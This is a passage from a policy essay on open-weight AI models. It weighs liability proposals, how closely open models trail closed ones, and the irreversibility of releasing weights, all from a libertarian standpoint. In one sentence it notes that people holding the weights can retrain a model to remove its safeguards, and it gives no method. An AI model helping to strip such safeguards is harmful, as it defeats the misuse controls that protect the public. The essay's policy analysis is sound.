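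*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) proposes the term "open spectrum AI" because systems can be free and public in some respects and not in others. A developer may publish a model's weights but keep the training data and code private. The weights are billions of numbers, which nobody can read for flaws as a programmer reads source code. Outside researchers can still usefully run tests and look for patterns inside the model, but "many eyes" find fewer problems than they would in ordinary open-source software.

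Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, disputes that open-source AI breaks up entrenched oligopolies. He wants developers of open models to meet the same legal standards as everyone else, with a narrow safe harbor for genuine noncommercial research. A libertarian can accept part of this, because giving something away does not normally excuse the giver from responsibility for harm, and a company that releases a model for free may still profit from related services.

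How well open models guard against monopoly depends heavily on how far the best of them trail the best closed ones. If the gap is only a few months, customers who are refused access to a closed model, or charged too much for it, have a reason to wait for an open one that is nearly as good, but few will wait several years. Users still depend on a few rich companies to train the open models.

The short lag between closed and open models weakens a monopoly, but it also makes dangerous abilities harder to control. If a closed model can do something dangerous, its developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. A few months later, an open model may have similar abilities without any of those controls. Developers can add safeguards to an open model before release, but users who have the weights can retrain it to remove them.

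A developer could instead try to make the model less dangerous during training, for example by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. The model might still learn some hacking skills from ordinary programming material, so the developer would need to test it before release. If someone later finds a danger the tests missed, releasing a safer version will not replace the copies people have already downloaded.

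As Thierer's argument implies, an American licensing rule could not stop a foreign company from publishing a model's weights abroad. The rule could bar American companies from offering the foreign model, but enforcing it against individuals would mean policing what people download and run at home. Stolyarov's program gives him strong reason to oppose that policing.

His program also contains an argument for caution. In a passage on weapons and engineered pathogens, the Nevada Transhumanist Party concedes that it is "impossible to un-learn" the knowledge behind them. Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. If the model's worst likely use is fraud or spam, a libertarian can reasonably say that the police should pursue the criminals and leave the developer alone. But if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, Stolyarov's stated principles would count against publishing its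 weights, because the people at risk would never have consented and nobody could undo the release.
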